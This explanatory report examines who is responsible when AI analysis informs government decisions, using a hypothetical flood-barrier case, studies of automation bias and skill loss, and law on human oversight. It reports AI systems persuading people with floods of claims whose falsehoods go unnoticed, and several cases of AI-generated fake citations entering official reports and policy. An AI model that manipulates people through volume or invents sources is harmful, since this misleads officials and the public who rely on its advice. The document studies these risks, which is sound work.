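Machines that keep learning after they are sold disrupt this arrangement. Matthias imagines lifts in an office tower that adapt to the building's traffic by trial and error. They leave an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a meeting at great cost. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted this, because the system had changed its own settings since it was installed. The manufacturer also couldn't have removed all such errors, because the system learns by making them. Matthias concludes that society must either give up these machines, which he considers unrealistic, or face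 cases in which nobody has enough control to be responsible.

The flood model differs from the lifts in important ways. Its output sits in a briefing for months before anyone acts on it, engineers can stop it learning and test it first, and the minister controls whether to build. (His argument would apply more directly to the barrier's gates, if the ministry let the software that closes them go on learning from each storm.)

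The minister may not know enough to judge the advice. Matthias considered having an expert check the machine's work, but thought this would fail where people needed it most, because they use such machines when no expert is available. A ministry might buy a flood model for the same reason. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) proposes replacing the single idea of a gap with two, "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments", and the minister's problem is closer to the epistemic kind. Her ignorance may excuse her for missing an error in the storm data, but not for failing to ask about tests.

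Danaher's 2016 paper separates the question of who pays for harm from the question of who deserves punishment. Payment is easier to arrange, because the law can make manufacturers pay whether or not they were at fault, or a public insurance fund can compensate the victims. Punishment is harder. Danaher argues that when an agent causes serious harm, people look for someone who deserves to suffer for it. As robots act more independently, they will cause more of the harm. But robots are not fit to be blamed, and often their makers won't be either, because the makers neither intended the harm nor recklessly ignored the risk. People will therefore want retribution and find nobody who deserves it, a problem Danaher calls the retribution gap.

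Evidence for his premise about human psychology includes experiments in which people punished those who broke a group's norms even when doing so left them worse off. Other studies found that people match a punishment to how blameworthy the offender seems, even when they say they care more about deterrence.

Danaher fears that people will fill the gap badly by finding scapegoats, or will lose faith in a legal system that punishes no one, though he doesn't claim that anyone has to fill it. After a flood in 2075, with the minister long dead, angry residents could easily blame a maintenance manager who had little control over what went wrong.

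One remedy would be to make senior managers answer for their company's robots as commanders answer for their troops, and to announce the rule in advance. Danaher warns that this can be unjust too. After the Second World War, the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita was executed for his soldiers' crimes, although communications had broken down and he allegedly didn't know about the crimes. A rule that made the minister guilty of every flood would risk the same injustice.

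*Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)* (2020) questions the desire for retribution itself, using a debunking argument against the intuitions behind it. But even if philosophers had shown those intuitions to be unreliable, a government would still have to deal with the anger in 2075.

### Are the gaps real, and are they bad?

In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, Daniel Tigard argues that the technology doesn't create a responsibility gap. In outline, he argues that if investigators can trace a harm to people, those people are responsible. If they can't, and the machine isn't a fit target for blame either, then it was a mistake to demand someone to blame, and no responsibility is missing.

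Tigard also thinks that responsibility is flexible enough to accommodate new technologies. People already answer for employees they supervise and dogs they have trained, even though they don't control every movement. The ministry could answer for its automatic gates in the same way. Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, likewise connect the dispute to older ones, especially about how much weight a theory of responsibility should give to reactions such as resentment and gratitude.

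Peter Königs accepts that responsibility gaps may occur but sees little reason to worry about them. In his view, they can arise only where nobody was careless or malicious. A careless engineer remains to blame however independently the machine behaves, so engineers still have an incentive to be careful.

Champagne (2025), in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”*, replies that a responsibility gap is bad by definition, just as a calamity is. This isn't convincing. Matthias himself describes a technician who loses a remotely controlled vehicle on Mars because of a sandstorm and a 20-minute radio delay. Nobody is responsible and society bears the cost, but it is hard to see what has gone wrong morally.

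Champagne has a better objection, but it applies only to machines that are autonomous in a strict sense, close to having free will, and a flood model is not. Such a machine would break the causal link to its makers, so nobody could trace its behaviour back to their carelessness. Königs seems to be right that nobody is to blame if everyone took proper care with the barrier and a rare storm still floods the city.

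However, other things besides blame can go missing. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (Danaher, 2022) summarises five gaps that a European Commission report on driverless cars distinguished. They look very different from one another when applied to the flood of 2075.

| Gap | Who is missing | The barrier in 2075 |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation | Anyone to pay for the damage | The state can pay |
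| Accountability | Anyone to explain publicly what happened | The ministry can, if it kept good records |
| Culpability | Anyone who deserves blame | There may be nobody, and that may be fair |
| Obligation | Anyone with a duty to prevent harm | Parliament can assign the duty before the barrier opens |
| Virtue | Anyone disposed to take responsibility | This depends on the officials, and no law can guarantee it |

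Only the culpability gap follows from the principle that people are to blame only for what they could control. A government can close the compensation and obligation gaps by making rules in advance, even for outcomes nobody could have foreseen. So Matthias's argument, even if sound, doesn't defeat the case for a named human owner. That case is mainly about duties that somebody accepts beforehand, and a person can accept a duty to explain and correct a decision without accepting guilt for every result.

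Danaher's more radical reply, in a 2022 paper, is that some gaps are welcome. He focuses on tragic choices, where obligations conflict and any decision does some wrong. Protecting the port at the village's expense could be one. People cope with such choices by pretending they aren't tragic, by passing them to somebody else, or by deciding and bearing the distress and the blame. Passing the choice to another person only moves the distress to them. A machine feels none, so Danaher thinks delegating some tragic choices to machines could spare people a real burden, provided nobody then insists on tracing responsibility back to a person.

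The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci objects that hospital managers who let a machine divide their budget remain as responsible for the result as if they had divided it themselves. Danaher answers that people can be blameless for delegating a tragic choice even when they could not be blameless for making it, as when two sides in a dispute agree to go to an arbitrator. He also doubts that people should be blamed for tragic choices at all.

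Danaher's proposal applies only if the system is reliable and takes the competing values into account, people discuss the delegation openly beforehand, and they keep enough hard choices for themselves to preserve their moral abilities. The barrier case does not meet the reliability condition, because nobody can check a century of projections before building. Delegation might not remove the burden either. Before the software can choose between the port and the village, somebody will probably have to enter a number for how much the village counts, and that person will have faced the tragic choice. Danaher acknowledges that algorithms can make such trade-offs harder to ignore, which is a version of this problem.

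He is more persuasive about what should happen afterwards. If the minister chose carefully between the port and the village, parliament shouldn't punish her because the village lost. It can still insist on hearing her reasons without blaming her.

### Shared and institutional responsibility

Looking for one responsible person can also hide how many people shaped the outcome. Buddeberg draws on the political theorist Iris Marion Young, who thought legal liability was a poor tool against injustices that many people sustain together. Each of them can plead ignorance, point to an employer or say they were powerless. Young proposed that everyone whose actions help maintain an unjust arrangement shares a responsibility to change it, in proportion to their power and position. She was thinking of clothing factories, and she counted consumers and even the exploited workers among those who share this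 responsibility.

For the barrier, the list would include the firm that supplied the model, the developers who profit from protected land, and the voters who pay lower taxes because the ministry chose the cheaper design. This kind of responsibility suits long-term decisions because it is forward-looking. It doesn't end when the minister dies, since anyone who benefits from the barrier in 2060 takes on a share of the responsibility.

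The ministry can also take on much of the responsibility, since it can explain the decision from its records and reopen it after the minister has gone. But it cannot feel how serious the choice is, and punishing it may satisfy nobody. Danaher notes in his paper on retribution that after the 2008 financial crisis, many people wanted individual bankers punished and were not content with fines for their banks.

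Responsibility that belongs to everyone may move no one to act. Susienka warns that it can be spread so thinly through a community that nobody notices their share. The philosopher Karl-Otto Apel, on whom Buddeberg also relies, offers a way to avoid this. He held that all members of a society share responsibility for discovering common problems, discussing them, and making sure that somebody is assigned to deal with them. On this view, shared responsibility comes before individual responsibility but doesn't replace it. Citizens and members of parliament needn't know how to read a flood model, but they share a duty to make sure that a named official is in charge of the barrier. If that post is empty in 2060, the people who let it lapse will share responsibility for the problems that go unnoticed as a result.

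## Do people who receive AI advice still make the decision?

Putting a named official in charge of the barrier achieves little if she approves whatever the software recommends. Many governments try to prevent this by requiring human oversight, meaning that a person can review, correct or stop what an AI system recommends or does. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 laws, guidance documents and manuals that call for it. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as the European rule in the SCHUFA case does. Fourteen emphasise that officials may depart from the algorithm's advice. The other seven call for "meaningful" human involvement, but none defines the word precisely.

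Green's main criticism is that these policies assume people can adequately check a machine's output, which most people can't. Decades of research describe automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking or to miss what it doesn't flag. A minister shows this bias if she accepts a storm estimate that contradicts the tide records on her desk, or if she never considers moving the port because the system's output didn't include that option. Training reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it.

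People sometimes trust advice too much, and they also reject it at the wrong times. According to Green, police in London thought that a face-recognition system's matches were correct about three times as often as they were. American judges, by contrast, often overrule risk scores, but typically to detain defendants whom the tool recommended releasing. Giving officials more freedom to disagree would help the police only if they could tell correct matches from incorrect ones, and it has not improved the judges' decisions.

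Green also argues that oversight rules give false reassurance and shift blame onto junior staff. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false face-recognition match, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score in sentencing, and upheld one man's sentence because the judge would have imposed it without the score. Green points out that this is contradictory, because a score that cannot change a sentence is useless, and one that can requires a stronger safeguard than a judge's discretion. He would require agencies to produce evidence that oversight works before they adopt an algorithm.

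Most of Green's evidence concerns risk scores and older decision aids. Language models now give officials advice in fluent paragraphs, and several recent experiments have tested how well people handle such advice.

### When the advice is wrong

*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment closest to government work. The researchers gave 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles charities 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about who qualifies for food assistance. Thirty-one worked alone, and 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question. The researchers had written the suggestions in advance, so they could set the chatbot's accuracy anywhere from 53% to 100%.

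Caseworkers without chatbot suggestions answered 49% of the questions correctly. Those with the best chatbots, which were at least 96% accurate, scored 27 percentage points higher, and even the worst chatbots raised scores by 8 points. These averages don't show how caseworkers did when a suggestion was wrong. On the 35 questions for which some caseworkers saw a wrong suggestion, the share of correct answers was as follows.

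| Question | No suggestion | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 75% | 85% | 30% |
| Medium | 54% | 79% | 22% |
| Hard | 22% | 68% | 13% |

Wrong advice did the most damage on questions caseworkers could usually answer alone. On these easy questions, a correct suggestion added about 10 points and a wrong one removed about 45, so a chatbot would have to be right more than 81% of the time (45 divided by 55) to help. On hard questions, where caseworkers alone did about as well as random guessing, it would help if it were right more than about 17% of the time. Only four of the 35 questions were easy, so the 81% figure is rough. Still, the results suggest that a ministry should be most careful about introducing AI advice where its staff are already competent.

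The caseworkers could not tell how accurate their chatbot was. The correlation between its perceived and actual accuracy was only 0.04. They reported following about 70% of its suggestions, and their agreement with it did not vary significantly with its quality. Even when every suggestion was correct, they answered only 65% of the hard questions correctly.

Doctors with some training in AI were vulnerable to bad advice too. NEJM Clinician describes a trial in which 44 physicians, who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI, worked through six fictitious cases with the option of consulting ChatGPT. The researchers planted serious errors in the advice available to half of the physicians, and that half scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. The course did not prevent this, and because the trial had no untrained group, it cannot show whether the course helped at all.

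In a larger set of experiments, 1,372 people solved reasoning problems and could consult a chatbot. They accepted its faulty reasoning 73.2% of the time and overruled it 19.7% of the time, according to Slashdot's *'Cognitive Surrender' Leads AI Users To Abandon Logical Thinking, Research Finds*. Shaw and Nave's paper on the research, *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, defines "cognitive surrender" as adopting an AI system's output with minimal scrutiny. It was more common among people who trusted AI more and among people who enjoyed hard thinking less. Consulting the chatbot also made people more confident, even when it had misled them.

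That last result matters for accountability, because a confident official is less likely to ask for a second analysis. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025) describes a similar misjudgement in a trial by the research organisation METR, in which software developers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed they had been 20% faster. Developers have much better tools now, so the slowdown may have gone, but the trial is still a reason not to treat officials' own opinions of whether AI improves their work as evidence that it does.

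### Officials who do push back

Some studies of real officials are more encouraging. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, software estimates the risk to a child when somebody reports possible neglect or abuse, and staff decide whether to investigate. A fault once caused the software to display wrong scores for some families. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga et al., 2020) found that staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. Green mentions this study briefly and contrasts it with the others.

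It probably deserves more weight than that, because these were real cases and the staff did not know that anyone would study their response to the errors. They also had their own information, including what the caller had said and the family's records, whereas the caseworkers in Los Angeles had only a few facts about a fictional client and what they remembered of the rules. A minister who receives a sea-level projection is in a position closer to the caseworkers', unless her ministry employs hydrologists who have read the tide records themselves.

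*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments, with 605, 904 and 1,345 Dutch participants, that compared advice from an algorithm with the same advice from a human expert. Participants did not follow the algorithm more than the expert, so there was no sign of automation bias in that sense. In the experiment with 904 people, however, participants were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype about an ethnic group, whoever gave it, which the researchers call selective adherence. This did not reappear among the 1,345 civil servants in the last experiment, who took part soon after a scandal in which Dutch authorities had used a discriminatory algorithm to look for benefit fraud. The scandal may have made them more careful, but the experiment could not test that.

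The causal-share measure described earlier would not detect selective adherence, because an official who often rejects advice scores high even if she accepts only the advice that fits her prejudices.

Experts can also be too sceptical of algorithmic advice. In six experiments, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019, *Algorithm appreciation*) found that lay people gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. People who made forecasts for a living relied on algorithmic advice less than lay people did, which made them less accurate.

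*People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains*, which reports nine studies with 4,820 participants, suggests why this may be worse for distant forecasts. People seem to mind the first few units of error much more than later ones. Suppose, for illustration, that displeasure grows with the square root of the error. A model that always misses the sea level by 36 centimetres causes 6 units of displeasure. An expert who is exactly right half the time and wrong by 100 centimetres otherwise causes an average of 5, so people will prefer the expert even though her average error is larger, at 50 centimetres. When nobody can be precise, a chance of being exactly right becomes attractive. A minister might therefore reject a projection for 2100 that she ought to use, while accepting a wrong answer about this year's planning rules.

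### Are people and AI better together?

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments to test whether people and AI catch each other's errors, as supporters of human oversight often hope. On average, combinations did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better by itself, by 0.23 standard deviations. The losses were concentrated in tasks that involved making a decision. Combinations tended to gain when people alone were better than the AI system alone, and to lose when they were worse.

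Those experiments date from before mid-2023, so few of them used language models. The caseworker trial found the same pattern with newer technology. Caseworkers scored 76% when advised by chatbots that were at least 96% accurate. Gosciak and colleagues call this the "AI underreliance plateau" and attribute it to a lack of trust.

A person who is usually less accurate than the system can still improve the result if her judgement counts for more when she has good reason to be sure. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (Yáñez, Luo and colleagues, 2024) combines human and machine predictions this way. For the method to work, both people and machines must be more confident when they are more likely to be right, and they must find different questions difficult. The method also changes the person's role, because a formula weighs her opinion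 and produces the answer. An official with final responsibility weighs the system's advice herself. This makes it easier to hold someone accountable, but it depends on her skill at weighing advice, which the caseworkers lacked.

### What happens to people's own skills

An official can overrule bad advice only if she or her staff could have done the analysis without it. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) tested whether using AI weakens that ability. In their first experiment, participants solved 12 fraction problems, and some participants had GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and set three more problems. Participants who had used it solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, while those who had worked alone solved 73% and skipped 11%.

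The comparison was not quite fair because the researchers had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the early problems, and weak participants in the AI group could pass that test by copying answers. A second experiment, with 585 people, corrected this by testing everyone beforehand. The gap shrank to 71% against 77%, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. An experiment on reading comprehension found effects in the same direction as the experiments on fractions.

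How people used the assistant seemed to matter. In the second experiment, 61% of those who had it said they mainly asked for answers, and they later solved 65% of the problems without it. People who asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as those who had never had the assistant, and people who ignored it solved 89%. Participants chose how to use it, so those who asked for answers may have been less motivated. Their scores before the experiment were similar to everyone else's, so a difference in skill is a less likely explanation.

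Ten minutes of work on fractions is very different from a career in flood engineering. Participants earned nothing for right answers, and some may have skipped problems because they were annoyed at losing their helper. A three-month study of chess clubs, reported by Knowledge at Wharton, provides better evidence of lasting harm. Students who could ask an AI tutor for help whenever they liked improved by 30%, while those who received help only at moments the system chose improved by 64%. INSEAD Knowledge adds that students with help on demand practised less and knew they were relying on it too much but couldn't stop.

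Judging whether news is true takes skills closer to a minister's. In an MIT study, people identified false stories more accurately with AI assistance, by about 21 points. Their ability to identify false stories without AI then fell by 15%, according to MIT News.

In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026), a summary of his own experiments for a policy audience, Nicolas Spatola connects the loss of skill with the failure to notice errors. Both human and algorithmic advice changed people's decisions, their confidence and how well they judged their own performance. Human expertise had the stronger influence, which is the subject of *Exploring the superiority of human expertise over algorithmic expertise* (Spatola, 2023). In later work on AI and efficiency, tools that gave direct answers were associated with growing reliance. When such a tool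 then gave wrong guidance, people who had come to rely on it missed even obvious errors. The 2026 article gives no sample sizes or effect sizes, so the trials by Liu and Gosciak are stronger evidence, but both are consistent with the sequence Spatola describes, from reliance to missed errors. For example, officials who had stopped checking a reliable flood model would be out of practice when it failed.

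### Advice that persuades

In the trials so far, AI systems supplied answers, but they can also argue for them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments covering 18,978 conversations. The researchers come mainly from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems.

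In most of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system that argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. The figures below compare these participants with people who chatted with an AI system about something unrelated to politics.

| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
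|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online participants | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, researched them for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. The coaching let 43 of them practise against the AI system that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place.

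The AI systems seem to have won by writing more. They wrote about 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 and took a minute and a half. When the researchers held an AI system to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasive effect well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants hardly noticed falsehoods. The share of claims that were wrong had a correlation of only 0.05 with the feeling that the other side had lied or made things up.

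The AI advantage extended to donations. People who talked to an AI system about Save the Children donated 21 pence more of a £1 bonus than people who discussed something else, while those who talked to professional fundraisers for the charity donated about 7 pence more.

Most of the change in opinion faded. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A voter with years to reconsider may therefore return to roughly her original opinion, but a minister who signs a contract the next morning won't have time to reconsider first. The barrier will remain even if her enthusiasm for it fades after a month.

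The participants were online volunteers who did not have to act on their views, and a ministry's system would not normally be instructed to win an argument, though a supplier could give it such instructions. An honest system could also have some of the same effect by accident if it answered every doubt with more facts than the minister had time to check. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among participants who knew more about an issue and 7.0 points among those who knew less, so knowing the subject gave limited protection.

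### What might help

Many policies require a system to explain its advice, but explanations don't always help officials find mistakes. Green cites experiments in which explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more, and others in which seeing how a model worked made its errors harder to spot. This may be because people treat the presence of an explanation as a sign of quality without testing its content. Spatola refers to Stanford research that found explanations reduce over-reliance when checking them is easier than doing the task and the person has a good reason to check. An explanation that quotes the relevant rule might meet those conditions for food assistance. There is no such rule for a storm surge in 2090, and checking the model's reasoning may be as hard as building another model.

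Asking officials to decide before they see the advice has better support. This is a cognitive forcing function, a design that makes people think before they can accept an answer. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested several such designs with 199 people, including one that asked for a decision first and one that made people wait for the advice. These reduced over-reliance more than explanations did, but they mainly helped people who already enjoyed hard thinking. People also gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, so a ministry that makes the setting optional should expect its officials to turn it off.

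Officials who write down their own figure first may also defend it against a better one from the AI. Logg and colleagues found that people's preference for algorithmic advice weakened when the alternative was their own estimate rather than another adviser's.

The time needed to form an independent view depends on the decision. If an official needs two hours for a small flood scheme, 300 schemes will take her 600 hours, and her managers will probably object. For the barrier, a month of independent work by a separate team costs little compared with building to the wrong height.

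Tools can also prompt people to think without giving them an answer. The chess researchers suggest alerts that mark a decision as important without recommending a move. In the ministry, software might point out that the ranking changes if the marsh is given a value, and leave the officials to work out what follows. The MIT Media Lab expects tools that ask questions to support independent judgement better than tools that give answers, but warns that they may be slower and less accurate in the short run. Evidence for such tools is still limited. Liu's comparison of hints and answers was not randomised, and the chess students were learning a game rather than making decisions for other people.

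Based on the persuasion experiments, one option is to limit how much a system writes and how fast. This would probably make it less persuasive, but participants who talked to the restricted system also felt they had learned less, by about 12 points on a 100-point scale. A short briefing can also leave out a risk the minister needs to know about, such as the 4% risk hidden by the modelling team's cutoff.

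A ministry could test whether any of these remedies works on its own staff by copying the caseworker experiment, planting known errors in practice briefings and counting how many the officials find. Spatola recommends repeating such tests after people have used a system for some time, since reliance grows with use.

### What carries over to the barrier

Almost all of these experiments tested one person at a time, for minutes or hours, on questions with known answers. Ministers and boards decide in groups, over months, and usually don't find out whether they were right.

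The lack of feedback probably makes things worse. The caseworkers could not judge their chatbot over 45 questions, even though most of them knew the subject at least slightly. In real work they would eventually hear about some of their mistakes, because clients would lose benefits and complain, but the minister will get no such correction.

A group could be better or worse than one person at noticing errors. Suppose each of five advisers has a 30% chance of noticing a serious error. If they work independently, the chance that at least one notices it is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. If all five read the same AI summary and the error isn't visible in it, they may all miss it, and the chance could fall towards 30% or lower. The number of advisers therefore matters less than whether some of them have seen other evidence. More time also helps only if someone uses it to look at other evidence.

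Accuracy is also the wrong measure for the value judgements in the minister's decision. Green describes experiments on simulated bail and sentencing decisions in which judges, law students and lay people who saw a risk score unknowingly gave more weight to risk relative to other considerations. The score influenced what they cared about as well as what they believed. A minister whose briefing opens with a flood probability for each design may similarly start to treat flooding as almost the only thing at stake, yet sincerely report that she weighed everything.

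Before she opens the briefing, it would help her to record what she wants the barrier to protect and what she would give up for it. If her priorities are different afterwards, she can ask whether she learned something that justified the change or whether the order of the figures caused it. Writing down her own guess at the sea level would be less useful, because it would do little about the effect of that order and she would probably guess badly.

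## Who answers when AI analysis is wrong, in law and in practice?

Suppose the sea-level projection in the minister's briefing is wrong, so she builds the barrier too low. The law partly determines whether anyone can hold her accountable. Most rules about AI cover decisions about individuals, such as loans, jobs and benefits. Rules about how officials and company directors use advice fit her decision better, although they predate AI.

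### Rules written for AI

The member states of UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, adopted its *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* in November 2021. It allows people to hand control to an AI system in limited contexts, but the system "can never replace ultimate human responsibility and accountability". Under it, governments should always be able to attribute responsibility to a person or an existing legal entity, such as a ministry or a company, and should not give AI systems legal personality. A person should make the final decision when its effects are irreversible or hard to reverse, as with the barrier.

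The Recommendation is not binding, so residents could not sue the ministry for ignoring it. It also does not specify what a final determination involves, so the minister who read the ranking in the car and signed could claim to have made one.

The European Union's AI Act is binding and more specific. Under Article 14, companies that supply "high-risk" systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and to keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months.

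Neither article requires an organisation to show that its overseers catch errors, which is the evidence Green wanted. The duties also haven't taken effect yet. In July 2026 the EU postponed them to December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

The list of sensitive uses includes hiring, exam marking, credit scoring, public benefits, policing, border control and the courts. It also includes safety components in road traffic and in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. It doesn't include flood defence, and a model that helps a ministry compare designs isn't a safety component. The study behind the barrier therefore probably falls outside Articles 14 and 26, even though it may affect more people than any hiring tool.

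British law has a similar limit. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone assessing this must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling. People affected by such a decision can demand information about it, put their case, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Parliament didn't define "meaningful" much more precisely than the policies Green surveyed, though ministers can make regulations about which cases qualify. These rights apply only to significant decisions about a person whose data the system processed, so, like the SCHUFA ruling, they don't cover sea-level projections.

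American federal guidance may reach further. In April 2025, the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21, telling agencies to take extra precautions with "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect rights or safety. The definition extends to critical infrastructure and public safety. If a federal agency chose a flood barrier based mainly on a model's ranking, the model could well qualify. The agency would then have to test it beforehand, assess its impact, monitor it, train the staff who use it and maintain human oversight. However, the memorandum is an instruction from one part of the executive branch to the rest, and an agency's chief AI officer can waive some of the requirements in writing.

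### Older rules about taking advice

Administrative law governs how public bodies use their powers, whether or not they process anyone's personal data. In England, when Parliament gives an official a decision, she must make it herself. In *Lavender v Minister of Housing and Local Government* (1970), a firm wanted to dig gravel from good farmland. The housing minister refused, because his policy was to reject such applications whenever the agriculture minister objected. The court quashed the refusal because the agriculture minister had in effect made a decision that the law gave to the housing minister.

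The housing minister could lawfully have asked his colleague's opinion and followed it. His mistake was to bind himself to it in advance. A ministry would have the same problem if its rule was to build whichever design the model ranked first. It would be harder to win a case against a minister who had no such rule but signed without thinking, since she could say she had considered the ranking and agreed.

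English law lets civil servants take decisions in a minister's name. The Court of Appeal accepted this in *Carltona v Commissioners of Works* (1943), partly because the minister answers to Parliament for what officials do. That reasoning doesn't extend easily to software, which a minister cannot discipline.

Refusing to treat an automated output as a decision can also hurt the person who relied on it. In the Australian case *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the tax office sent a man a computer-generated letter that seemed to free him from further interest on his debt. Two of the three judges held that the letter was not a decision, because no official had reached that conclusion by a mental process. The tax office could therefore still pursue the interest.

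American courts examine the reasoning behind a policy more directly. In *Hennepin County, Minnesota v. United States Department of Health and Human Services* (2026), a case about grants for preventing teenage pregnancy, Judge Christopher Cooper of the US District Court for the District of Columbia applied a test that would also suit a decision about a flood barrier. An agency must act reasonably and explain itself reasonably. It fails the test if it overlooks an important aspect of the problem or if its explanation contradicts the evidence before it. The court considers only the reasons the agency gave when it acted, even if its lawyers think of better ones later.

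That last rule matters for AI because a language model can produce a plausible justification for almost any decision in seconds. If an American official acted on a ranking she couldn't explain and someone sued, reasons she then got from a chatbot would not help her in court.

Administrative law still offers little protection against an honest mistake about the distant future. Judges do not replace an agency's judgement with their own, so they can uphold a decision based on a projection that turns out badly wrong if officials had good reasons to trust it. Claimants must also act quickly, and in England they normally have at most three months from the decision to bring a claim.

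Company law lets directors rely on advice, but they must still think for themselves. In Delaware, the US state where many large companies are incorporated, directors are fully protected if they rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers, or from experts whom the company chose with reasonable care. Suppose the directors of the company that owns the port must decide whether to move it inland. If they consulted an AI system directly, they might not have this protection, because the statute refers to advice from a "person". They would be safer relying on an engineer who had used the system and checked its results.

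British directors must exercise independent judgement. Australian law presumes that a director's reliance on advice was reasonable only if she made her own assessment of it. In a 2011 case about the property group Centro, the directors had relied on their staff and outside auditors and approved accounts that listed about A$1.5 billion of short-term debt as long-term. The judge held that they should have read the accounts carefully enough to notice the error, since they knew about the debts. By the same reasoning, the port's directors could leave the storm modelling to specialists, but should notice if the model depended on a railway line they knew had closed.

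### Sources that did not exist

The best-documented recent failures involve invented references. Language models produce these easily because they can write text in the form of a citation whether or not the work exists.

On 10 April 2026 South Africa's government published a draft national policy on AI that included a commitment to future generations. According to iAfrica, a letter from the civil rights group Article One found at least six invented sources among the 67 in the draft's bibliography. Daily Maverick gives the example of "Müller Schmidt 2024", a supposed article in a real law journal. The draft used this article to justify its categories of high-risk AI and its rules on control over data.

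Nobody has shown exactly how the false sources got into the draft, but the communications minister, Solly Malatsi, called unverified AI-generated citations "the most plausible explanation". His department had relied on them, and the Cabinet unknowingly did the same when it approved the draft. News24's journalists exposed the problem. allAfrica's *South Africa* (2026) reports that Malatsi withdrew the draft on a Sunday in late April, 16 days after publication, and promised "consequence management for those responsible for drafting and quality assurance". The damage was limited because the draft was still open for public comment and had no legal force.

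The consultancy Deloitte made similar mistakes in two countries. Australia's employment department hired it to review an IT system that helps penalise jobseekers who don't meet their obligations. Academics alleged that Deloitte's report contained invented references and quotations, and the Australian Financial Review reported the allegations in August 2025. Deloitte then told the government that generative AI tools had introduced errors into the footnotes and reference list. It issued a corrected report and refunded part of its fee.

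Deloitte also wrote a 526-page report on healthcare for the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador, which the province released in May 2025. In November The Independent, a local news site, reported that it contained false citations. Deloitte corrected them. According to iAfrica, the Canadian government has since changed its contract terms to require suppliers to disclose every intended use of AI.

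In both countries, Deloitte said its findings still stood. That may well be true, but if it could replace the sources without changing the findings, the findings weren't based on those sources. A parliamentary committee could reasonably ask what they were based on. A refund compensates the government for poor work without requiring anyone to answer that question or defend the recommendations.

In the American case, the false sources were part of a policy that people could challenge in court. On 23 June 2026 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) invited applications for grants to reduce teenage pregnancy. It required programmes to promote abstinence and "body literacy", which it defined as the ability to understand how the body functions in good health. Its notices cited seven articles on body literacy. Kate Talmor, a lawyer for the plaintiffs, looked for them and reported that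 two appeared to be made up and three were not in the journals cited. For one of those three, according to Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026), the real article was about infections among adults with several partners, but HHS had cited it for a claim about adolescents.

Two counties and two non-profit organisations sued in July. On 19 August Cooper ruled that the policy was probably unlawful. He described the false citations as "a hallmark of AI-generated citations" but did not find that anyone had used AI. He did not need to, because HHS had to give a reasoned explanation however it drafted the notices. HHS had also used vague terms, given no good reason for requiring abstinence teaching everywhere, and dropped earlier policies without acknowledging the change.

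The plaintiffs won only part of what they wanted. In *Order on Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, Cooper (2026) stopped HHS from implementing the policy until a final ruling. He did not restore the existing grants that HHS had cancelled, worth about $67 million according to Common Dreams, because he wasn't sure his court had the power to do so. HHS did not answer the Washington Post's request for comment, according to HealthDay's *Community health grants spared for now* (2026). The plaintiffs sued HHS itself, so the judge didn't have to establish which official wrote the notices or who approved them.

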